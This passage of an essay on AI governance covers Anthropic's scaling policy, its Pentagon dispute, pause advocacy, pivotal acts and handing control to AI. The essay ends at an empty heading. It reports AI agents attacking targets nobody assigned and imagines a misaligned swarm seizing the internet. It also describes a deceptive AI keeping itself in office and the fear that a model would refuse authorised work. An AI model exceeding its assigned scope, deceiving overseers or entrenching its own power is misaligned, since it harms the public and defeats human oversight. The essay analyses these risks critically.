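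Barnett's forecast could still be right if Metaculus's was. This comparison counts any federal mandate for safety checks as fulfilling his forecast, which is generous to him. If the chance of a mandate by January 2029 was 25%, reaching 60% by the end of 2034 would require a 47% chance of one in the following six years, assuming none had passed by then (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.47 ≈ 0.60). Reaching 90% would require about 87%. The lower end of his range therefore looks plausible even on Metaculus's more pessimistic forecast, but the upper end would require a sharp change in federal policy. The Metaculus forecast also predates the break-ins and the Democratic victory in the midterms, both of which should raise it somewhat.

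Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument has held up better than his basement scenario. The break-ins of 2026 were what he called smoke, because everyone could see them and the president still disputed them. But fear of embarrassment, his explanation for why people ignore smoke, explains little of what happened next. In September, heads of technology companies were asking for regulation while Trump and Congress held back, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards. Published polls also served part of the purpose of a fire alarm by making it public knowledge that most Americans were worried.

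By then, many people were willing to say that AI was dangerous, but those who controlled the legislative calendar did not want to act. Barnett had expected public alarm to lead to law, and Yudkowsky had expected common knowledge of the danger never to form. Neither gave much attention to the possibility that a few officeholders would block the law despite widespread alarm. Public response was stronger than the pessimists expected, but policy responsiveness was weaker than Barnett expected.

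### Pause advocates

Several campaigners for a pause now argue from the expectation that the public will listen, which they once had reason to doubt. A new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in early December 2026 to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s campaign for a nuclear freeze. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the group's director, Phil Aroneanu, predicts a growing wave of public pressure. He thinks even people who want to "let it rip" know their position is untenable, and that when it breaks, "it's going to break dramatically".

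Aroneanu still expects Congress to be slow, and therefore argues for a pause, which would give legislators time to write a good law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act takes a similar approach, with a pause that would last until safety rules were ready. According to The Standard, the House version would apply the pause to any system that used at least 10^25 computing operations. This approach answers Barnett's worry about hasty rules, because careful rules would later replace the crude pause. It works only if legislators are willing to pass the pause and later lift it. If the pause seemed pointless afterwards, people could also be less willing to accept another when they needed it.

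Although Yudkowsky had argued that there would be no fire alarm for advanced AI, he still appealed to the public, calling in *Time* magazine in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. One person who replied to Barnett's essay had become slightly more hopeful that year that governments might eventually agree to stop AI development entirely, because of the same events that had persuaded Barnett to ask for less campaigning.

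### Advocates of targeted rules

People who want narrower rules have mostly changed their minds about what companies will do voluntarily. After the 2026 break-ins, LawAI (2026), a research institute on law and AI, said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". It called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and more information about how companies use models internally, all before the next major incident. This is more regulation than Barnett's advice implied, but it is the kind of well-defined rule he favoured.

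Nat Purser directs American policy work at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers. She told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and states had put pressure on Congress by passing their own laws. Her reasoning supports Barnett's forecast but not his advice about campaigning, because she thinks public attention has made a deal more likely.

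Amodei has raised a concern about tone similar to Barnett's. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes his complaint that "some of the least sensible voices" had dominated earlier debates about AI policy. He thought they had put people off with language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In the model's terms, he was suggesting that a bad campaign can lower the probability of a rule as well as its quality. But restraint did not secure a federal law either, and in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its own pledge to pause.

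### Sceptics of regulation

Barnett became more sceptical within a few months of his essay. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2024), he argued that societies usually regulate new technologies too heavily and that he could hardly name one they regulated too little. He concluded that pushing for more rules on AI would probably take society even further past the best level of regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave as counterexamples synthetic biology and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He also thought AI was badly underregulated, even leaving aside the problem of controlling it, because a foreign power might steal a system that could greatly speed up AI research.

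Positions in this dispute depend on how the regulation someone expects compares with the regulation they think best. Barnett and Aroneanu both expect a strong public reaction. Barnett concludes that advocates should hold back because he fears too many rules, while Aroneanu wants them to press harder because he thinks only a halt is enough. Barnett's position also rested on other beliefs, including that AI would probably be fairly easy to align with human intentions and that faster progress could save many lives, so a different forecast of public response might not have changed his mind.

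Other sceptics see the public reaction itself as the danger. A 2026 commentary from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education argues that the consensus for immediate action rests on speculation, and that economists should become more sceptical when everyone agrees. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner says the Trump administration overcorrected when it "skittishly" abandoned its light-touch approach as models improved. If this account is accurate, it is modest evidence for Barnett's forecast, since even a government opposed to regulation became more cautious as AI became more capable. *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, rejects a pause as the wrong solution.

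Some opponents of new rules think existing ones already provide much of the protection needed, because regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration greatly slow the use of AI where mistakes could do serious harm. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes and disputes this view. It reasonably describes hospitals, but the break-ins of 2026 happened while companies were testing models, before any hospital or bank had to approve them.

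The argument against a pause in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* would hold under almost any forecast of the public's response. The paper compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, because AI may eventually drive most economic growth. It also argues that human extinction would not end everything valuable, since digital minds might live on. Someone who accepts this reasoning will oppose a pause whether the public is indifferent or alarmed. Most voters would probably reject the claim about extinction if they heard it.

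## Companies that decide in place of governments

While governments hesitate over AI, the companies that build it decide how much risk everyone else runs. Lovely quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that a constant theme of his essays is "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Yet in 2026, without instructions from any legislature, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, refused to let the American military use its models for two purposes, and called on the whole industry to slow down.

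### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the later change to the policy, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

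Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to the second list unless others follow it too. Its remaining commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

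| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
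| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises leave out a close race against a careless competitor, which may be the most dangerous situation of all.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic also said that no single company could put the strictest safeguards in place. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently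 not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Government inaction was also part of the explanation. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that by the time models needed such safeguards, the world would see the danger and governments would help. By 2026 it had concluded that government engagement was "a long-term project" that would not happen by itself as AI improved. It listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among the problems that made the old policy unworkable. This is nearly the opposite of Barnett's forecast, and it led Anthropic to promise less. But a voluntary pledge is most valuable when governments fail to act, and Anthropic gave up its pledge partly because they had failed. A pause would also have reduced the company's revenue, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced the decision.

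Anthropic's chief executive and a senior member of staff propose changes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Outside experts must review some of the company's risk reports and may publish their criticisms, but they cannot block a revision. A later edition of the policy (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. Anthropic gives the public reasons for its decisions, but the public cannot remove the people who make them, so the company is only partly accountable.

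### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week, Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on military use. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, already used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts with the department had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted permission for "any lawful use".

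In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede". He said officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems and to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". They also threatened to force the company to drop its safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private production. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

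Fortune (2026) reported that by 28 February Trump had ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. In March the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The designations allowed the government to stop contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

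Anthropic won in California in August, when Judge Rita Lin found that one designation broke the statute and unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the statute concerned Anthropic's actions, not its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa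 Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. But the Washington ruling rests on rather weak evidence of danger. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved. Most software suppliers can send updates, though few build refusals into their products.

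On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic's supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse the request. Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels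 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Who should limit military use

The case for leaving these limits to elected governments rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of a software company. If every supplier wrote its own limits into military software, private companies would be making defence policy, and a commander might discover during an operation that the software would not carry out an order. Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

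The case for Anthropic starts from the difference between refusing to supply something and forbidding others to use it. A company that declines a contract leaves the government free to buy from someone else, and Amodei offered to help the department move to another provider. Most people think individuals may refuse to take part in what they believe is wrong, even when it is legal, and a company's staff and owners do not obviously lose that freedom by working together. On this view, the department was entitled to end the contract, but the designation went further by interfering with other companies' choice of supplier.

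Anthropic's refusal on autonomous weapons has a stronger basis than its refusal on surveillance. Amodei's main claim about the weapons was that current models are too unreliable, which a manufacturer is well placed to know. On surveillance, he argued that some of what the department might do is legal "only because the law has not yet caught up". For instance, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Many people would agree that the law should forbid this, but Anthropic knows no better than they do what the law should be.

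The effect of a refusal also depends on the number of suppliers. Only a few companies build frontier models, and Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers had asked their company for similar limits. If every frontier company adopted the same limits, they would constrain the military almost as a law would, though no legislature had passed them. Congress could settle the question by writing the limits itself or by requiring companies to supply the models. In an interview published by Singju Post (2026), Amodei asked Congress to set formal guardrails. Until it does, the president and Anthropic are both deciding a question that Congress has left open. The president has a stronger claim than Anthropic to speak for the voters, but that claim is still incomplete.

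### The call to slow down

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. According to The Decoder, he called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft.

By September Amodei wanted more than inspections, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thought that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved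 little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay set out a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
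3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Agreements between competitors to hold back their products can break antitrust law, and Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination would need government support. But he thought companies should work on voluntary standards in parallel with legislation, because "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). His essay linked to an open letter by AI employees that is also titled "Pacing the Frontier."

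Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The pledges would let outsiders see what the companies were doing but did not oblige any company to slow down. Amodei also wanted governments to help, but Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China.

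*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) reported that embedded evaluators had started work with Anthropic. By then, the White House accord had recommended similar steps to other companies. The essay also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objected that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can make the risk small.

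Anthropic can keep its promise to stop only if it can tell when it should. Kornbluh quotes a warning in the company's share offering documents that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Companies list even remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic intends to do this. The admission is still awkward, because a company that cannot verify how its models behave may miss the point at which it promised to stop.

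### The argument from consent

In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal ask whether the pursuit of AGI is something that democracies should allow at all. Debates about safety rules usually skip this question, and Lovely accuses Amodei of skipping it too. When Amodei writes that society must have a say in "how this technology is used", he takes it for granted that someone will build the technology. The argument behind Lovely's criticism has three premises:

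1. People whom others expose to a grave risk are entitled to a say in whether to run it.
2. The companies building frontier AI expose the public to such a risk.
3. The public has had no say.

If all three are true, the companies are wronging the public even if no disaster ever happens.

The first premise is more plausible if "a say" means a share in a collective decision, such as a vote for the legislature that licenses a dam. If it meant a veto for each person, nobody could build a dam or an airport. The premise should also cover only grave risks, since otherwise legislatures would have to debate even the minor risks of new household products. LeCun would reject the second premise because he thinks the danger is exaggerated. Amodei can hardly reject it, because he has written that a swarm of misaligned agents could cause catastrophic damage within about a year.

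Lovely writes that nobody voted for AI that replaces human workers, "nor would they if given the chance", and he asked Amodei whether any country's public would allow recursive self-improvement if asked in a referendum or a citizens' assembly. Perhaps none would, but the argument does not depend on that, because the public is entitled to be asked whatever its answer would be.

Companies have sometimes consulted the public. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project once convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles that guide Claude. Lovely dismisses such exercises as little more than "market research", because the company decides whether to use the answers. He is right that they don't give the public a real say, since the results bind nobody and the exercises don't cover whether to build the model.

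Amodei went further when pressed in a CBS interview in September. The journalist Jo Ling Kent asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would, to "the right combination of governments", but then retreated to "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance" that would take years to arrange. He worried that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and after the dispute with the Pentagon he had some grounds for this. Lovely compares his position to that of an entrepreneur who develops nuclear weapons first and is merely open to letting governments have a say in their use. The comparison is an effective argument against private control, but, as Dahl conceded, citizens did not have much of a say when governments owned the bomb either.

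### Markets, existing law and competition

One reply to the argument from consent is that the public already has a say through what it buys. Townhall (2026) calls the free market "a different form of democracy" and argues that AI is already developing democratically, even if people's actions contradict what they tell pollsters. It adds that fear tends to outweigh everything else when people vote, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. It also doubts that voters can judge an invention before it exists, citing the remark often attributed to Henry Ford that his customers would have asked for faster horses.

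Purchases are evidence that people find AI useful, but not that they accept a risk of catastrophe. They are no evidence at all about the views of people who never use AI but would die in the same disaster. A customer might wish that nobody had built Claude and still subscribe, because cancelling one subscription would not make the world any safer. Anthropic can't easily dispute this, since it gives much the same reason for refusing to pause alone. The fear of endless voting is more reasonable, but it is an objection to referendums on every invention, and the consent argument applies only to the few that could kill people on a huge scale.

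Another reply is that existing law permits the work. Elected legislatures made that law and can change it, so citizens have had their say through their representatives. Most risky businesses get their permission this way. The reply has become stronger since 2024. California's legislators debated frontier AI at length and chose disclosure over a ban, and the European Union chose testing and risk reduction, so the public in those places has now had a say.

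It remains partly true elsewhere that companies decide in place of governments. A legislature that has never voted on a danger has not approved it, and most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would threaten cannot vote in California or the EU. Anthropic also cannot easily defend its decisions by saying they are legal, because it told the Pentagon that legality was not enough where the law had fallen behind the technology. Conversely, if the Pentagon's defenders hold that whatever the law permits has democratic approval, they must accept that Anthropic's refusal had it too, since no law obliged the company to offer Claude without limits.

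The most serious reply is that a company which stops alone hands the lead to others. In its policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. A small calculation with invented numbers shows what this requires. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and two rivals have a 3% chance each. If the three chances are independent, the total risk is:

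1 − 0.99 × 0.97² ≈ 6.9%

If the careful company pauses and its rivals continue as before, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9%. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if it pushes each rival's risk above roughly 3.5%. This could happen if the careful company's research and example had been keeping its rivals safer, or if the rivals sped up after taking its customers. If they slowed down in response, the total risk would fall further. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how much the company influences its competitors, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high estimate of that influence.

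Even a correct estimate would show only that stopping alone is unwise, not that the public had agreed to the risk. The reply is better read as a reason to seek consent through governments, which can bind every company within their borders at once. Amodei says he wants roughly this. A company in that position should at least support laws that would restrain it. Anthropic's record here is mixed. It backed SB 53, and Amodei has called for an agency with the power to block models, but the draft bill the company circulated in October would have allowed intervention only when a disaster was imminent. Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to one side in the midterm campaigns, so it is helping to shape the process it says it would defer to.

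### Expertise and authority

Companies might instead claim that they should decide because they understand AI best. Townhall comes close to this when it writes that few people become chief executives because many lack the vision to see where the future is heading. The philosopher David Estlund answered this kind of claim in *Democratic Authority* (2008) with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He granted that some people know better than others what a society should do, but denied that this gives them any right to rule.

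Estlund argues that political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Experts may also share biases that nobody has noticed. AI researchers openly disagree about the danger, so a company that claimed authority as an expert would have to choose which experts to believe. Engineers' knowledge is still a good reason to consult them, and to take Amodei seriously when he says that a model is too unreliable for a weapon. Declining a contract requires no authority, so Estlund's argument counts against Anthropic deciding how much risk the public should run, but not against its refusal to supply the Pentagon.

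Estlund allowed for authority without actual consent. He imagined a flight attendant who starts giving orders after a plane crash so that the passengers can help the injured. A passenger who refuses to follow her orders does wrong and still has a duty to obey. Someone who believed that only a careful company could prevent an AI catastrophe might claim similar authority for it. But the passengers can see the wreckage and that her orders help, while the public cannot check whether one company's lead makes anyone safer. Unlike the attendant, the company would also have helped create the danger.

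Estlund thought that democratic decisions have authority partly because democratic procedures tend to do better than chance at finding good answers. If legislatures did no better than chance at preventing catastrophe, their authority over AI would be weaker on his account, although it would not pass to the companies.

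## Proposals to act without democratic approval

Estlund denied that expertise gives anyone a right to rule. A person who expects legislatures to let a catastrophe happen may still conclude that somebody should prevent it without waiting for democratic approval. Hardly anyone recommends this outright, but several writers have made arguments that lead towards it. They differ over whether the actor would be a superpower, an AI developer, an emergency government or AI itself.

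### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than care. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. If anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from household items, no government could have kept the secret for long, and a few malicious people could have destroyed many cities.

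The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
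- No institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Changing people's motives would not help much, because even a few people could do enormous harm with a sufficiently destructive technology. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a technology destructively whatever the penalty. That is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss about 80.

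Bostrom therefore considers much stronger policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers check whatever it flags. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Surveillance within countries would not stop countries from racing each other, so some dangers would also require a body that could overrule governments. He gives the race to build superintelligence as a possible case, since a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

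Voters could in principle approve all of this, and Bostrom expects that they would after a few cities were destroyed. He thinks they might even accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. But he doubts that anyone could build such a system in time once the danger was obvious, which is a reason to build it before most voters see the need. He also writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose safety on everyone else, which would not require democratic approval.

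Bostrom reaches no overall verdict. He accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government committed to a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A system that several independent parties had to unlock together would reduce the danger, but he does not claim that anyone knows how to build one.

Frontier AI does not yet require measures as extreme as monitoring private homes. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so inspectors could monitor data centres instead. That would change if small groups could afford to train such models.

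Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised a more basic objection in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*. They argued that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars had come to define which risks to humanity matter, using values that most people do not share. Under Bostrom's 15% threshold, for example, a plague that killed a fifth of humanity would count as devastation, but a permanent world police state that kept everyone alive and productive would not. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that covers any permanent ruin of humanity's potential, and someone has to choose between the two. A narrow group of forecasters can still be right that a disaster is coming, but Cremer and Kemp's objection shows that they have no special claim to decide what everyone should give up to avoid it.

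### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky's proposal gives the decisive role to whoever first builds AGI safely. The term "pivotal act" comes from a 2015 article on the website Arbital. According to the forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the article reserved the term for actions that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". The post criticizes the term's current use for anything that delays AGI by a few years.

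In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that such an act was necessary. He expected a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone unless its makers had learned to control its aims. Chips were widespread and methods kept improving, so he thought about five other groups would be able to cause the same destruction within two years of the first. If the careful groups merely refrained from building such an AI, a careless one would cause the disaster later. The first group with a safe system would therefore have to use it to stop all the others. His usual example was destroying every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI models. He said he did not advocate this and mentioned it only to show roughly how powerful the system would have to be.

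In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agreed that AGI could cause extinction and that an unsafe project would probably appear if the world allowed it, but he rejected the conclusion that the first developer must stop the others by force. He argued that a company would have surprising capabilities long before it had AGI, and that it could demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

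Critch also argued that merely planning a pivotal act would make the world more dangerous. Staff move between companies, so rivals would learn of the plan, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and race harder to avoid being the victims. A company planning one would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and as it grew, its employees would start to suspect one another. If it gained a decisive capability, it would feel pressure to act before anyone could stop it. Critch wanted humanity to have some emergency means of disabling an out-of-control AI system, but he objected to AI developers planning it. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested that many people and institutions could change humanity's course together, which would require more coordination but involve less extreme risk.

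One reader replied that people who consider pivotal acts have usually given up on persuading governments, so telling them to leave the matter to the United Nations does not help. The break-ins of 2026 offer some evidence on this disagreement. As Critch predicted, seeing what AI could do moved many outsiders who had paid little attention before. But five months later, no government had responded with a new legal limit on what a company may train.

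A separate problem arises when several groups are each able to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues call it the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose that a drastic act would be a mistake, that ten groups could carry it out, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it wise. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If any one of ten groups can act alone, the most overconfident group decides for all of them, even if the other nine judge correctly. Requiring several groups to agree before any of them acts would remove most of this risk.

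The plan also depends on a technical achievement that Yudkowsky himself thought unlikely. He argued that no weak and obviously safe AI could stop every rival, so the developer would need a system capable of killing everyone and would have to get that system's aims right on the first serious attempt. If the developer wrongly believed it had succeeded, it would cause the catastrophe it meant to prevent.

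Yudkowsky now puts his hopes in governments. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he describes a draft treaty that would gather the most powerful AI chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He admits that the treaty would rely on force, but distinguishes the predictable force of law, which people can avoid by obeying, from violence by individuals. *Announcing* (2026), an update from his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the institute has worked since 2024 to persuade policymakers and the public that a global halt is needed.

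### Safety before rights

A government that suspends democracy in an emergency is a more familiar danger than a company that disables its rivals. The political theorist Ross Mittiga asked whether such a government could be legitimate in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021). His argument about climate change would apply to any large enough threat.

Mittiga distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe and can be expected to continue doing so, for instance by securing food and water and preventing avoidable catastrophes. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways that those subject to it can accept. Today most people think this requires democracy and individual rights, but in earlier times people might have cared more about a ruler's religion or family. The two are usually compatible,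 but Mittiga argues that when they conflict, safety takes priority because no government can be legitimate without it. Many people already accept this in wartime, and democracies restricted movement and assembly during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Mittiga thinks climate change may present the same conflict. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax, and protesters in France defeated a fuel tax increase. If democratic decisions like these prevent a government from averting disaster, legitimacy may permit or even require authoritarian power. He calls this a warning rather than an endorsement, and says that people who want to avoid authoritarian government should prevent the emergencies that would justify it.

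By Mittiga's argument, a government that undermines its citizens' future safety may already lack foundational legitimacy. This would include a parliament that let AI companies build something lethal. But Mittiga is discussing what governments may do, so his argument doesn't support a company acting on its own.

Mittiga also leaves open, as a separate empirical question, whether authoritarian governments do better. Safety can justify suspending elections only if people are safer without them. In the pandemic, autocracies showed no clear advantage. On climate, *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that regime type is not the main constraint, since fossil fuel interests can capture policy in autocracies as well as democracies. ZNetwork's *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy*, a direct reply to Mittiga, argues that Western countries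 have failed on climate because they have too little democracy.

That reply fits American AI policy fairly well, because Trump and the leaders of Congress resisted the restraint that most Americans wanted. Emergency powers would have gone to Trump, so anyone who wants an authoritarian government to restrain AI has to explain why its leader would want to do so.

It is also unclear who would declare the emergency. Thomas Hobbes thought that people should accept almost any ruler able to keep the peace, and Mittiga criticises him for not explaining who judges whether the ruler is still protecting them. The same problem arises in an AI emergency, and it is more severe than in a flood or a war because people can see those for themselves.

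### Handing control to AI

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea that humans might be wise to give AI positions of control. His proposal concerned aligned AI, meaning AI whose aims match the interests of the people it serves. He rejected the view that AI should replace humanity regardless of what humans want. He described the state as a provider of services such as public order, and saw no reason a machine should not provide them if it did so better.

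Alexander's mildest version is to build AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy itself, to prevent a coup. If the soldiers obeyed the president, the president could seize power, and if they obeyed several officials jointly, those officials could form an oligarchy. In a stronger version, a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president, and voters choose between ordinary politicians and a candidate that is wiser, incapable of lying and closer to their own opinions. In another, each citizen has an AI representative that learns their political views and negotiates with other citizens' representatives, though the citizen can always overrule it.

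People could adopt any of these versions by voting, and an AI president who faced re-election would still be accountable. The mildest proposal, an army that enforces the constitution on its own judgement, may be the hardest to reverse. Its reading of the constitution would be final, because citizens who thought it mistaken would have no other army to call on. Human soldiers pose a similar problem, but they disagree among themselves, and many would hesitate to fire on their neighbours.

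Alexander's argument depends on the AI being as good as he supposes, which he asks readers not to dismiss as impossible. Such an AI may well be possible, but voters would still need a way to tell an honest candidate from one that had learned to appear honest, and no reliable test exists. A deceptive AI that controlled the government could keep itself in office permanently, whereas a bad human president normally leaves after four or eight years.

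The comparison with services also overlooks that elections help to settle whose wishes prevail, as well as who carries them out. A president has to choose between groups who want incompatible things, whereas everyone agrees on what a rubbish-collecting robot should do. Amodei's objection to government by AI, that efficiency does not justify autocracy, would apply even if the AI were perfectly honest.

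### Power without people

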